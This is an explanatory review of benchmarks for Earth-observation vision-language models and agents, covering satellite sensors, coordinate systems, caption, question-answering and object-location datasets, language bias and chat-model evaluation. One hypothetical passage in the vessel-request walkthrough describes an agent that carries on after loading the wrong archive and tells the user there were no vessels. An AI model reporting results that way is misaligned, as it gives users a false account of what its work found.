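# Benchmarks for Earth-observation vision-language models and what they reveal about agents

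## Satellite images, vision-language models and agents

Earth observation (EO) is the gathering and analysis of data about the Earth's surface and atmosphere, mostly from satellites and aircraft. Its imaging side is called remote sensing. People use it to map floods, track forest loss and look for illegal fishing, but until recently they had to know the sensors and software to do so. Vision-language models (VLMs) might change that. They take images and text as input, and most answer in text, so someone with no training in remote sensing can ask a question in ordinary words.

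Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with reference answers. The first collections that pair satellite images with text date from 2016, and most later ones use items with one image, one question and one answer. Since about 2024, some of the interest has moved to agents, which are systems in which a model chooses actions, receives the results and decides what to do next until it has met a request. An agent may have to find the right image before it can analyse it, and finding it depends on many properties that ordinary photographs don't have.

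### What a satellite image holds

A phone photograph stores red, green and blue (RGB) values for each pixel, while the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites store 13 values, one for each spectral band, or slice of the spectrum. According to NASA, the bands run from about 442 nanometres, in the blue, to about 2,200 nanometres, in the shortwave infrared. Most are invisible to the eye but useful, because healthy leaves reflect far more near-infrared light than red light, and water absorbs most of the near-infrared.

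The ground area covered by each pixel also matters. Sentinel-2 has four bands with 10-metre pixels, six with 20-metre pixels and three with 60-metre pixels. At 10 metres, a large container ship is about 30 pixels long, and a car is too small to distinguish from its surroundings. *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (2026), a survey, lists question-answering datasets that range from 1.5 centimetres to 10 metres per pixel, so a question about vehicles can be easy in one dataset and unanswerable in another.

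NASA's *Resolution* explains that a satellite with finer pixels usually sees a narrower strip of ground, so it takes longer to return to the same place. Landsat 8, an American satellite, takes 16 days, while two Sentinel-2 satellites together take five. The acquisition date therefore matters when interpreting an image. If no satellite passed over a harbour on the day in question, or clouds covered it, there is no usable picture to ask a model about.

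Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works without daylight because it sends out its own pulses and records how much energy comes back, and it works through cloud because its wavelengths are centimetres or longer. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, a satellite working at a wavelength of about 5 centimetres would need an antenna some 4,250 metres long to distinguish objects 10 metres apart. Engineers instead create a "synthetic" long antenna by combining a series of echoes that a short one collects as it flies along. The resulting image doesn't look like a photograph, because brightness depends on the roughness and structure of the surface rather than its colour, and a grainy pattern called speckle covers everything.

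Ships show up well in radar images, but they are tiny. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) contains 991 radar scenes from the Sentinel-1 satellites for training ship detectors. An average scene measures 29,400 by 24,400 pixels at 10 metres each, or roughly 294 by 244 kilometres, and a vessel is a few bright pixels. The boxes around all the marked objects cover 0.005% of the image area. Many ships broadcast their position by radio through the Automatic Identification System, and Paolo and colleagues matched those broadcasts to the bright spots. Satellite detection is needed because some crews switch the transmitter off to fish illegally.

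Finally, a satellite image is tied to a location on the Earth. A coordinate reference system (CRS) defines how the coordinates in a dataset correspond to places on the Earth and what units they use. QGIS's *Coordinate Reference Systems*, a guide from the makers of a free mapping program, describes the two that matter most here. WGS 84 gives positions in degrees of latitude and longitude. Universal Transverse Mercator (UTM) gives them in metres and divides the world into 60 zones, each 6 degrees wide, so a region the size of an ocean crosses many of them. If someone loads one layer in UTM and another in WGS 84 without converting either, the two appear in completely different parts of the map. QGIS converts layers automatically by default, but a script that an agent writes may not. A less obvious mistake is to treat degrees as a unit of length. A degree of longitude is about 111 kilometres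 at the equator and shrinks to nothing at the poles, so a program that makes this mistake will still run but give incorrect results.

### How a VLM turns an image and a question into text

Most VLMs that converse about satellite images consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a large language model (Weng, Pang and Xia, 2025, *Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing*). The encoder compresses the image into lists of numbers. The connector converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then generates an answer from the converted image and the question.

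GeoChat (Kuckreja, Danish and colleagues, 2023), an early chat model for satellite images, takes an image of 504 by 504 pixels. Its encoder cuts the image into 1,296 square patches and turns each patch into 1,024 numbers. A small network then converts each patch's numbers into 4,096, the length the language model uses for each token (a piece of a word). The image therefore adds 1,296 tokens to the question.

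The answer comes out one word at a time. If *x* is the image, *q* the question and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on the words of the answer, then the model estimates

P(*w*ⱼ | *x*, *q*, *w*₁, …, *w*ⱼ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next word given the image, the question and the words it has already written. It picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats. What stands to the right of the bar is all that the model has to go on, apart from what it learned in training. The date, the sensor and the coordinates enter only if somebody wrote them into the question or they are somehow visible in the picture. Even where GeoChat gives the location of an object, it gives a box on a scale from 0 to 100 across the image. That is a position in the picture and not on the Earth.

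Input size also matters. Shrinking an average xView3-SAR scene to 504 pixels across makes each pixel cover about 580 metres, which is longer than any ship. Cutting the scene into full-detail tiles instead produces about 2,900 tiles to examine. Newer models accept larger images, which changes these figures, but a person or a program still has to choose where to look.

Satellite images in RGB with text attached are plentiful, but *Lightweight Adaptation of General-Purpose VLMs for Multispectral and SAR Image Understanding* (2026) notes that multispectral and radar data with descriptions are much scarcer. One way around this is to convert the bands that a photograph lacks into ordinary images. *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (2025) does this for Gemini 2.5, a general model from Google, and adds a prompt that explains how each image was made. In a follow-up, *Unlocking Multi-Spectral Data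 for Multi-Modal Models with Guided Inputs and Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the model gets the normal RGB image and five others, including a false-colour image in which near-infrared replaces red, as well as maps that compare pairs of bands to highlight vegetation, water and moisture. With this method, a person decides which bands matter before the model sees anything.

### What an agent does differently

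A language model becomes the core of an agent when a program around it carries out the actions it outputs and returns the results to it. The survey *Agentic AI in Remote Sensing* (Alipour Talemi, Boone and Afghah, 2026) lists three components: a planner (usually the language model), an interface to tools, and memory. The tools can be any software, such as an image archive search, a map or a ship detector. A VLM can be one of the tools or the planner.

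*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version of the loop. At each step the model reads the request and everything that has happened so far, then writes either a thought or an action. A thought is text, such as a plan or a remark on the last result, that changes only the model's own record. An action has an effect outside that record. In most current agents it is a tool call, a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as loading images for a range of dates. The program runs the function and returns an observation, which is added to the record the model reads before writing its next thought. The full record of calls, results and final answer is the agent's trajectory.

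Their first experiments used Wikipedia and gave the model three actions. It could search for a page and get the page's first five sentences (or five similar titles if there was no such page), find the next sentence containing a given string, or submit a final answer. The model learned the format from a handful of worked examples in its prompt. When a search came back empty, it could search again under another name for the same thing. But Yao and colleagues found that an uninformative search result could derail the model's reasoning, and that the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

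When a VLM answers a question, the image and the question are fixed from the start. In an agent's loop, the input keeps growing, and what gets added depends on the model's earlier choices, so a bad choice at the second step becomes part of the evidence at the third. Reading a Wikipedia page doesn't change the page. Munir, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* that EO is harder in this respect, because steps such as changing the CRS or the pixel size alter the data that later steps use, sometimes permanently.

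### One request, step by step

*GeoLLM-Engine* (Singh, Fore and Stamoulis, 2024) gives an example of a request: "zoom into the Indo-Pacific region and show me the vessels during November 2021". GeoLLM-Engine is a web platform for testing agents, with a live map, image archives and a large set of tools. An analyst using such a platform would probably follow the steps below. Most of the tool names come from the paper's examples of similar requests.

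| Step | Possible tool call | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Move the map | `zoom_map` | The position and zoom level of the view |
| Load the archive | `db_load` | Which collection of images the later steps work on |
| Filter by place | `filter_coords` | Images outside the region drop out |
| Filter by date | `filter_date` | Only images from 1 to 30 November 2021 remain |
| Run a detector | A ship-detection model | A list of vessel positions now exists |
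| Plot the result | `scatter_plot` | Points appear on the map |

The user specified only the first step. The agent has to infer the rest from knowledge of how such analysis is done, and several choices are open. The Indo-Pacific has no agreed border, so the agent has to pick one, and it also has to choose a sensor. Optical images are easier to read, but cloud hides much of the tropical ocean, which is a reason to use radar. Some archives already include ship detections, which the analyst can fetch instead of running a detector.

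An agent can choose the wrong archive without getting an error message. To find vessels in the Indo-Pacific, it might load xView3-SAR, a large radar dataset made for vessel detection. The dataset's scenes come from European and West African waters, so filtering for the Indo-Pacific would return no images. The agent should infer from the empty result that it has the wrong archive, and it can then load another. If it carries on, it will plot an empty map and perhaps tell the user that there were no vessels in the Indo-Pacific in November 2021.

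A detector reports a ship's position as a row and a column in the image. Plotting the ship on a map requires converting that position to coordinates in the image's CRS, and often then to the map's CRS. A careful analyst would also mention that the images don't cover "during November" continuously. The two Sentinel-1 satellites together return to most coastal waters every six days, which makes about five snapshots in the month. These may show a ship that stayed in port every time and miss one that passed through between visits.

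By the end, the map view, the loaded data and the date window have all changed. Singh and colleagues treat this changed environment state as part of the result, along with the agent's written reply.

### One image, one question

One test item in *Asking like Socrates* (2025) pairs an image with the question "How many vessels are sailing in the image?", and the correct answer is a number. Such items often include an instruction to answer briefly. A ship-counting example in *Towards Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2025), for instance, calls for a single word or phrase. Other items are multiple choice. *Exploiting answer-invariant redundancies in satellite imagery for efficient VLM inference on edge* (2026) uses a fixed template for questions about how many aircraft are visible, with four options (0, 1–2, 3–9 or more than 9). A program determines the correct option using object labels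 that people had drawn earlier for another purpose.

This is a single-step prompt with fixed inputs, one expected answer and no action needed in between. The model may still generate lengthy reasoning. The model in *Asking like Socrates* generates smaller questions, first whether there is water and then how many vessels are in each half of the picture. This looks a bit like the ReAct loop, but every "observation" is the model's own interpretation of the same image. In the printed example, it counts four vessels in the right half at one point and five at another, and it receives no outside information to resolve the discrepancy.

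Single-step items are easy to make in large numbers, anyone can rerun them, and wrong counts are easy to identify. They also isolate one skill, which helps someone work out why a model keeps failing. But whoever made the counting item had already chosen the sensor, place, date and image crop, and had turned the data into a picture. Those steps are most of the work in the vessel request. Singh and colleagues object that existing benchmarks often rely on single-step prompts, and they compare sixteen earlier efforts with their own on five properties that matter for agents.

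The skill tested by the counting question presumably helps somewhat with the vessel request. An agent that can recognise ships can look at its own map and notice that the detector has marked a row of rocks as ships. But an agent may leave the recognising to a specialised detector and never use that skill, and a model that counts ships perfectly can still load images from the wrong month. So a good score on the counting question doesn't settle whether a model could handle the vessel request, and a bad score doesn't quite rule it out.

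## Caption, question and object-location datasets, 2016 to 2022

Single-step items like the ship-counting question go back to a handful of datasets from 2016 to 2022, some of which researchers still reuse even though harder benchmarks have appeared. The designers mostly wanted people with no training in remote sensing to be able to search satellite and aerial images. *RSVQA* (Lobry, Marcos and colleagues, 2020) was meant to let anyone type a question about an image and get an answer, and *RSVG* (Zhan, Xiong and Yuan, 2022) was meant to let ordinary users find an object by describing it. Captions served a similar purpose, since people can search an archive by text once every image has a description. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Models and Data for Remote Sensing Image Caption Generation*, had both image search and military intelligence in mind.

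Models in those years were much smaller than GeoChat, and each performed one task. Researchers usually trained a model on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest. A model could therefore score well by learning regularities specific to that dataset, such as stock phrases and the most common answers. The datasets turned out to contain many such regularities.

### Captions and word overlap

The first two caption datasets, UCM-Captions and Sydney-Captions, date from 2016 and reuse images that other researchers had collected for scene classification. UCM-Captions has 2,100 aerial images of places in the United States, 100 for each of 21 classes such as beach, runway and tennis court. Each image has five sentences, but Lu and colleagues point out that the sentences hardly differ between images of the same class. Sydney-Captions has 613 images cut from one large Google Earth picture of Sydney,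 and 242 of them show housing. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on it, almost every caption the model generated mentioned a residential area. The model's captions became more varied when the researchers cut the number of housing images to 50.

Lu and colleagues then built RSICD, with 10,921 images from Google Earth and three Chinese map services. Volunteers with some knowledge of remote sensing wrote the sentences. They had to use at least six words per sentence and avoid compass directions, because nothing in an aerial crop shows which way is north. They also had to avoid vague words like "large" and "many" unless there was something to compare with, though "many" appears in the paper's sample captions.

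RSICD was meant to have five sentences for each image, but the volunteers wrote only 24,333 in all, and 4,853 images got just one. Lu and colleagues filled the gaps by copying existing sentences at random, which brought the total to 54,605, so more than half of the sentences are copies. A larger successor, NWPU-Captions, has 157,500 sentences for 31,500 images, according to *Bootstrapping Interactive Image-Text Alignment for Remote Sensing Image Captioning* (2023).

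To score a model's caption, researchers compared its words with the reference sentences. The usual metric was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words. Let *p*ₙ be the share of the caption's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Then, apart from a penalty for captions that are too short,

BLEU-4 = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4).

One RSICD image shows four planes at an airport, and one of its reference sentences is "Four white planes are between two white buildings." Suppose a model writes "Four white boats are between two white buildings." Seven of its eight words match, as do five of its seven two-word runs, three of its six three-word runs and two of its five four-word runs. So

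BLEU-4 = (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 2/5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.59.

The caption wrongly describes an airport as a harbour, but its score is well above 0.37, the best model's score on the RSICD test images in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Another sentence for the same picture, "Some cars and two buildings are near four planes", is true but shares no two-word sequence with the first reference, so its BLEU-4 against that reference alone would be zero. Scoring against five references reduces this problem, but not if all five are copies of one sentence.

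Two other common metrics also measure overlap. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both sentences, even if other words come between them (seven of the eight words here). CIDEr gives less weight to n-grams that occur in many captions.

Lu and colleagues didn't fully trust these metrics either, and had people rate some captions. For a model trained and tested on RSICD, almost half of the captions had nothing to do with the main topic of the image, and 26% described it correctly. A model trained on UCM-Captions described 61% of the UCM test images correctly but only 4% of the RSICD ones. Some errors came from the wording of the training data. One model described buildings around a playground that had none, probably because "trees" and "buildings" often occur together in the captions.

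Searching for images by text didn't work very well. In the results that *Vision-Language Models in Remote Sensing* (2023) collects, one of the stronger methods ranked the right RSICD image in its top ten for 31% of the sentences. This figure probably understates how useful the method was, since someone searching for a beach with some trees would be happy with many of the beaches counted as wrong. More generally, Weng and colleagues write that models from this period often did well on test sets but struggled in large-scale use. Captioning models also couldn't answer questions about the images they described.

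### Questions generated from a map

Lobry and colleagues introduced visual question answering (VQA) for satellite and aerial images with a dataset called RSVQA. It contains over a million questions, and nobody had to look at an image to write them. The source was OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that volunteers edit. For each image, a program generated questions and answers as follows:

1. It picked a type of object at random, such as a road, a water area, a residential building or a construction area.
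2. Sometimes it added a shape or a size, such as "circular" or "small".
3. Sometimes it added a position relative to another object, such as "left of" or "next to", which meant less than 1,000 metres away.
4. It picked a question type (count, presence, comparison, area or rural/urban) and filled in a template such as "How many ___ are there?"
5. It looked up the matching map objects within the image's footprint and computed the answer.

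The program answered count questions with the number of matching objects, and presence questions with "yes" if that number was above zero. For area questions, it added up the areas of the objects. It answered comparisons by counting two kinds of object, and it labeled a place urban if the number of buildings passed a threshold. This method can produce odd questions that it's hard to imagine anyone wanting answered, such as whether there are more buildings above a circular religious place than roads in the image.

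There are two versions, each with about 100 questions per image.

| | Low resolution (LR) | High resolution (HR) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 772 | 10,659 |
| Questions | 77,232 | 1,066,316 |
| Source | Sentinel-2, 10-metre pixels | Aerial photographs, 15-centimetre pixels |
| Region | The Netherlands | North-east coast of the United States |
| Ground covered by one image | 6.55 square kilometres | 5,898 square metres |

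Errors in the map carry over into the answers. A volunteer may have missed a building or put it in slightly the wrong place, and Lobry and colleagues couldn't match the date of the map to the date of the image. Some answers also aren't visible in the image. The highest count in the LR version is 17,139 objects in an image of 65,536 pixels, or fewer than four pixels per object. Lobry and colleagues therefore replaced the LR counts with five ranges (0, 1–10, 11–100, 101–1,000 and more than 1,000), so 15 buildings and 95 buildings count as the same answer.

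Lobry and colleagues scored models by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and reported both the overall figure and the average across question types. The overall figure can hide poor results on a less common type. Suppose a test has 90 presence questions and 10 counting questions, and a model gets 81 and 5 of them right. Its overall accuracy is 86%, but the average of the two types is only 70% because it fails half of the counting questions. Lobry and colleagues' own model, which picked its answer from a fixed list instead of writing text, got 87% of presence questions right on the LR test set but 67% of counting questions.

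### The wrong image

Lobry and colleagues then checked how much their model depended on the images. They kept each question and its reference answer but replaced its image with a random one from the same test set. HR has two test sets. The first covers the same region as the training images, and the second covers Philadelphia, which was not in the training images.

| Test set | Accuracy with the right image | Accuracy with a random image | Drop in points |
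|---|---|---|---|
| LR | 79.08% | 73.78% | 5.30 |
| HR, test set 1 | 83.23% | 73.78% | 9.45 |
| HR, test set 2 (Philadelphia) | 78.23% | 72.51% | 5.72 |

Even a model that read images perfectly would get some questions right when given a random image, because that image often has the same answer. If the answer to a question is "yes" for three images in four, such a model would be right 62.5% of the time (¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼), down from 100%. A drop of five to ten points means that most of the accuracy didn't depend on having the right picture. Lobry and colleagues concluded that their models relied more on the question than on the image, a problem researchers call language bias. They took the larger drop on HR as a sign that the model got more out of sharper images, though most of that difference disappears in Philadelphia.

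Chappuis, Walt and colleagues (2023), in *The curse of language biases in remote sensing VQA*, traced the bias to the data. In the LR test set, the answer is "yes" for 75% of presence questions and "no" for 67% of comparisons. Someone who ignored the images and always gave the most common answer for each question type would score 57% on LR and 63% on the first HR test set. Also taking into account the object in the question, such as a small water area, raises the LR score to 71%, close to what Lobry and colleagues' model scored with random images.

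Chappuis and colleagues also edited two LR images by hand, removing a large patch of forest from one and adding a patch to the other. Every model they tried gave the same answer about forest before and after the edit. Forest is common in the Dutch images, so "yes" is a safe guess.

Other results were more encouraging. Their best model, which had a newer language component adjusted to the task, scored 84.9% on LR. It also did worse with a random image than a similar model trained on the questions alone, so it must have been taking something from the picture. To make such differences visible, they proposed reporting how much of the possible improvement a model achieves. If *A* is its accuracy with the right image and *L* is a lower bound, such as its accuracy with random images, the score is

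(*A* − *L*) / (1 − *L*).

By this measure, their best model scores 56% on LR, while the original RSVQA model scores (0.7908 − 0.7378) / (1 − 0.7378), or about 20%. The two models' accuracies are much closer, at 84.9% and 79.1%.

Yuan, Mou and Zhu (2023), in *Overcoming Language Bias in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering via Adversarial Training*, tried to remove the bias during training. Their network processes each question twice, once with the full image and once with a random crop of it. They assume that the crop doesn't help answer the question, so any correct answers in the second pass must come from the question alone. Training therefore penalizes the network for doing well on the second pass, and also for making similar predictions in the two passes. After training, only the first pass is used. The assumption seems doubtful for some questions, since a crop may well be enough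 to tell whether an area is rural or urban.

They also proposed a metric that combines accuracy with the random-image test. If *F*ₐ is the accuracy with the right image and *F*_q the accuracy with a random one, the metric is the harmonic mean of *F*ₐ and the drop:

*F*ₘ = 2*F*ₐ(*F*ₐ − *F*_q) / (2*F*ₐ − *F*_q).

On LR, the baseline, an earlier model, scored 82.97% with the right image and 75.62% with a random one, which gives an *F*ₘ of 0.135. The new model scored 82.27% with the right image and 69.77% with a random one, which gives 2 × 0.8227 × 0.1250 / 0.9477, or 0.217.

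The large gain in *F*ₘ comes entirely from the new model doing worse on the wrong images. With the right images, it was slightly less accurate on all four question types. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so *F*ₘ mostly measures the drop in accuracy between right and wrong images. The slight loss of accuracy might still be worthwhile if the model coped better with unfamiliar places, as Yuan and colleagues expect. But they tested it only on LR, where the training and test questions have similar patterns of answers, so their experiment can't show whether it does.

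### Finding a described object

In visual grounding, a model gets an image and a description of one object, and returns a box around that object. *Visual Grounding in Remote Sensing Images* introduced the first such dataset for remote sensing, RSVG, in 2022. The paper explains that existing methods struggled with the large scenes in satellite images. RSVG has 4,239 Google Earth images and 7,993 descriptions. The descriptions average about 28 words, and many locate the object by its relation to other objects.

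The metric is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and reference boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the reference box is 20 pixels long and 10 wide, and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 5 pixels along its length. The boxes share 150 pixels and together cover 250, so the IoU is 0.6. The usual threshold is 0.5, so this answer counts as correct, although at 10 metres per pixel the box would be 50 metres out of place. If the shift is 10 pixels, the IoU falls to 100/300, or 0.33, and the answer is wrong. The RSVG team's own method passed the 0.5 threshold for 59.4% of descriptions.

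Zhan and colleagues released a larger dataset in the same year, which later papers call DIOR-RSVG. It has 38,320 descriptions of objects in 17,402 images. A program drafted the descriptions from DIOR, an object-detection dataset in which every object already had a box and a category. It first worked out properties such as each object's colour, size and position in the image. If an object was the only one of its category in the image, the program filled a template with the category name and a few randomly chosen properties. Otherwise it used a property that set the object apart from others of its category or, failing that, a relation to another object. If it found neither, it dropped the object. People then checked the descriptions and corrected mistakes, which were most common for colour and shape.

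This procedure makes the descriptions unambiguous, but it also removes many of the hard cases. The category alone identifies 38% of the objects, so a model that can recognise a dam, for example, may not need to understand the rest of the description. The program would have dropped harder objects, such as one ship in a row of identical ships. Zhan and colleagues also removed every box smaller than 0.02% of the image, or about 11 by 11 pixels, which would exclude most of the vessels in xView3-SAR. Since each description fits exactly one object, a model never has to report that no object matches.

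Zhan and colleagues' own model reached an IoU of 0.5 for 76.8% of descriptions, but 0.9 for only 35.1%. Upright boxes also fit some objects poorly. A ship moored diagonally fills only part of its box, and the rest is water or other ships. *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Oriented Object Visual Grounding* (2026) therefore extends DIOR-RSVG with boxes that can rotate to follow the object.

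## Chat models and their instruction datasets, 2023 to early 2024

From 2023, several teams replaced earlier single-task models with chat models like GeoChat, built around a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Such a model could answer in free text, and could often caption images, answer questions about them and locate objects in them. It could also use general knowledge that the remote-sensing datasets lacked, for example that bare trees suggest winter.

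Researchers built these chat models mostly from pretrained components. According to Weng and colleagues, they typically first freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector between them. For GeoChat, Kuckreja and colleagues froze the encoder and the connector and adapted the language model with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In both cases, each training example has an image, an instruction such as "Describe the image in detail" and a reference response, and training raises the probability of each word of that response.

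Examples were hard to find because satellite images, unlike photographs on the web, rarely come with captions. One team had experts write new descriptions. Most others used programs and language models to turn older labels into dialogue.

### RSGPT and its hand-scored test

Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took the first approach in *RSGPT*, encouraged by an experiment in which a language model did remarkably well after fine-tuning on only 1,000 good examples. Five remote-sensing experts described 2,585 image patches of 512 by 512 pixels from DOTA, an object-detection dataset. Their captions, called RSICap, average 60 words. In one, the expert describes a triangular airport terminal, counts 20 large vehicles in the car park and mentions a plane with only the tip of its nose in the picture. The experts could also make reasonable guesses, such as that a plane above farmland was in flight.

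RSICap is training data. The test set, RSIEval, has 100 other patches from DOTA, each with one caption and about nine questions, for a total of 936 questions. They include how many cars are in the image (the answer is "Sixty-eight"), where a car park is, whether the image is in colour or panchromatic (a single greyscale band), and whether a ship is moving fast or slow, which presumably shows in its wake.

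The experts' reference answers and the models' responses were both free text, so Hu and colleagues scored the responses by hand. They scored 3,744 answers and 400 captions from four models. Each caption got separate grades from A to D for detail, the positions of objects and hallucination (describing things that aren't there). RSGPT got an A for hallucination on 98 of its 100 captions and for detail on 53, but for positions on only 18. BLIP2, a general model, also seldom hallucinated, but mainly because it wrote so little. It got a D for detail on 79 captions.

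RSGPT answered 65.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.3% for InstructBLIP, the general model it was built from. It got 81% of presence questions right, but 39% of counting questions and 36% of questions about relative position. Hu and colleagues also measured the relative error of the counts, since being off by two matters less for 68 cars than for three planes. BLIP2 gave the exact number more often than InstructBLIP (26% against 22%), but its relative error was far higher (32.7 against 0.73), so some of its wrong answers must have been very far off.

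A test of 100 images is small, and some question types have very few items. Each of the four models scored 0%, 33.3% or 66.7% on road direction, which suggests there were only about three such questions.

### Old labels rewritten as dialogue

GeoChat's training data are more than a hundred times larger than RSICap, and a largely automatic process produced them:

1. Kuckreja and colleagues took object boxes and categories from three detection datasets. Another model added its own predictions for missing classes such as buildings, roads and trees.
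2. A program worked out each object's colour from its pixels, its position on a three-by-three grid, and its size relative to others of its class. The largest fifth counted as "large" and the smallest fifth as "small", so a large car is still smaller than a small ship.
3. The program assigned relations between nearby objects according to their classes, such as "anchored at" for a ship in a harbour.
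4. Templates turned these properties into short descriptions.
5. Vicuna, a language model with no access to the images, received the descriptions and wrote questions and answers as if it could see the pictures.

The last step produced 65,000 multi-round conversations, 30,000 detailed descriptions and 10,000 complex questions. Kuckreja and colleagues added existing question-answering and scene-classification items, as well as items about locating or describing objects. The total was about 318,000 instructions, of which they kept 12,000 for testing.

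This method's weakness is that a language model can't check its text against the picture. Muhtar, Li and colleagues (2024) used Vicuna and GPT-4 in a similar way for *LHRS-Bot*, and even the worked examples in their published prompts contain errors. In one, the labels put a retail area and a meadow in the lower right of the image. The sample answer puts both in the upper right and describes a clear separation between them, although their boxes overlap. In another, the sample answer says that trees surround a baseball field, but none of the five captions it was based on mentions a tree. People cleaned the generated data afterwards, which probably removed some such mistakes.

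Other teams relied more on templates. *SkyEyeGPT* (Zhan, Xiong and Yuan, 2024) mostly reorganised public data into 968,000 samples. About 625,000 of these are questions generated from maps, taken from the high-resolution version of RSVQA, and only about 18,000 are conversations that mix tasks.

*EarthGPT* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) converted 34 datasets into MMRS-1M, a collection of more than a million image-text pairs. It includes radar and infrared images, though radar makes up only about 1% of the training samples listed in the paper. Each question-answer pair attached to an image becomes one round of a "conversation", so an image with five different captions produces a dialogue that repeats the same request five times, with a different answer each time. Combining the pairs into one dialogue reduces computation but teaches a model little about following a conversation.

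Chat models were often trained on the same older datasets. According to *A Survey on Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), both SkyEyeGPT and LHRS-Bot were trained on RSICD, UCM-Captions, both versions of RSVQA and the two main object-location datasets. The teams kept test images out of training, but high RSVQA scores can still come partly from the skew that earlier researchers found in its answers.

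### What counts as a right answer

Although these models can hold a conversation, the main tests reuse the item types of the older datasets.

| Type of item | What the model gets | How researchers score it | Models tested this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classification | An image and a list of classes | Right or wrong | GeoChat, EarthGPT, LHRS-Bot |
| Visual question answering | An image and a question with a short answer | Right or wrong | All four |
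| Object location | An image and a description of an object | Overlap between boxes, usually with an IoU threshold of 0.5 | All four |
| Captioning of an image or region | An image, sometimes with a box, and a request for a description | Word overlap with reference text | GeoChat, SkyEyeGPT, EarthGPT |

On the low-resolution version of RSVQA, Kuckreja and colleagues report an average accuracy of 90.7% for GeoChat, against 86.3% for the original RSVQA model from 2020. That is a modest gain for such a different kind of model. Both figures leave out counting questions, and Kuckreja and colleagues also left out area questions, because the answers are numbers that can fall into many categories. The other three teams also left out counting, which had been the original model's weak point. Hu and colleagues' results suggest it was still hard.

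GeoChat was designed to link its answers to locations in the image. When a tag such as "[refer]" precedes a description, the model outputs a box as four numbers and an angle of rotation. Kuckreja and colleagues built a new test of this ability using the same process that produced their training data. GeoChat's box passed the 0.5 threshold for only 10.6% of items, and for 2.9% of those with small objects. MiniGPT-v2, a general-purpose model, scored 7.6% overall.

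GeoChat did much better than MiniGPT-v2 at describing a region inside a given box, with a ROUGE-L score of 87.2% against 31.2%. But the reference descriptions come from the templates GeoChat was trained on, so part of this gap probably reflects familiar wording.

EarthGPT's scored tests use the formats in the table, plus detection of all aircraft in an image. On one set of questions, EarthGPT reached 82.0%, against 70.9% for the best specialised model. The scored tests use optical images. Zhang and colleagues show radar and infrared results only as examples, so the scores don't measure how well EarthGPT handles the sensors that set it apart from GeoChat.

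Zhan and colleagues noticed that word-overlap metrics score long captions unfairly, so they tried using ChatGPT as an LLM judge (a language model that checks whether another model's answer is correct). They gave it one reference caption from the Sydney dataset and one generated caption, and asked whether the second covered every object and relation in the first. SkyEyeGPT's captions passed 52% of the time. Among the three general models, MiniGPT-4 came first with 31% and MiniGPT-v2 last with 19%, the reverse of their ranking on the overlap metrics.

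The judge may still have been wrong, because it had no access to the image and a caption could cover everything in the reference but also add objects that weren't there. Hu and colleagues had found that MiniGPT-4 described sky and pedestrians that weren't visible in the satellite images. The judge was also prompted to decide whether the generated caption could serve as an alternative, which gave it more grounds to reject a caption, but MiniGPT-4 still came out ahead of MiniGPT-v2.

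### Four tries at the same question

Muhtar and colleagues also built a new test, LHRS-Bench, with 690 multiple-choice questions about 108 images. They collected the images from Google Earth instead of reusing public datasets, to avoid testing models on pictures from their training data. People wrote all the questions and answers. Each question has two to four options and may test several skills at once, such as recognising a type of building and counting them.

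Each model is asked every question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and must answer correctly all four times to get credit. With four options, a model that guesses has only a (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%, chance of getting credit for a question. The rule also makes scores look low. A model with an 80% chance of being right on each try would get credit for only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the questions if the tries were independent.

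LHRS-Bot scored 39.4%, slightly ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 39.1% and behind GPT-4 Turbo at 44.6%. On counting questions it scored 18.3%, lower than some general models with no special training on satellite images. Score differences on the rarer skills mean little because only 21 questions concern image resolution and 22 concern distance.

### Datasets for training, not testing

Researchers often list these tests beside much larger collections that serve another purpose. For instance, *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* puts RSICap's 2,585 captions in the same table as RS5M's 5 million. Collections like RS5M mainly supply image-text pairs for contrastive learning, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder to produce similar lists of numbers for an image and its matching text.

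Suppose a training batch contains *N* pairs, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between image *i* and text *j*. Training tries to increase

exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ),

the share that the right text gets among all *N* texts, and does the same with images and texts swapped. The constant τ controls how much small differences count. With τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.5 for the right text and 0.3 and 0.2 for two wrong ones, the right text gets a share of 0.84. After training, someone can search for images by text or classify a scene by comparing it with the names of the classes. But a model of this kind doesn't write answers.

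The collections differ mostly in where their text comes from. According to Weng and colleagues, the RS5M team searched general image-text datasets for remote-sensing keywords and used a captioning model to describe additional satellite images. *RemoteCLIP* (2023) converts the boxes and outlines in older datasets into sentences by fixed rules, and tests its model on 16 datasets. *SkyScript* (2023) has 2.6 million image-text pairs whose text comes from OpenStreetMap tags, which cover far more kinds of object than most labelled datasets.

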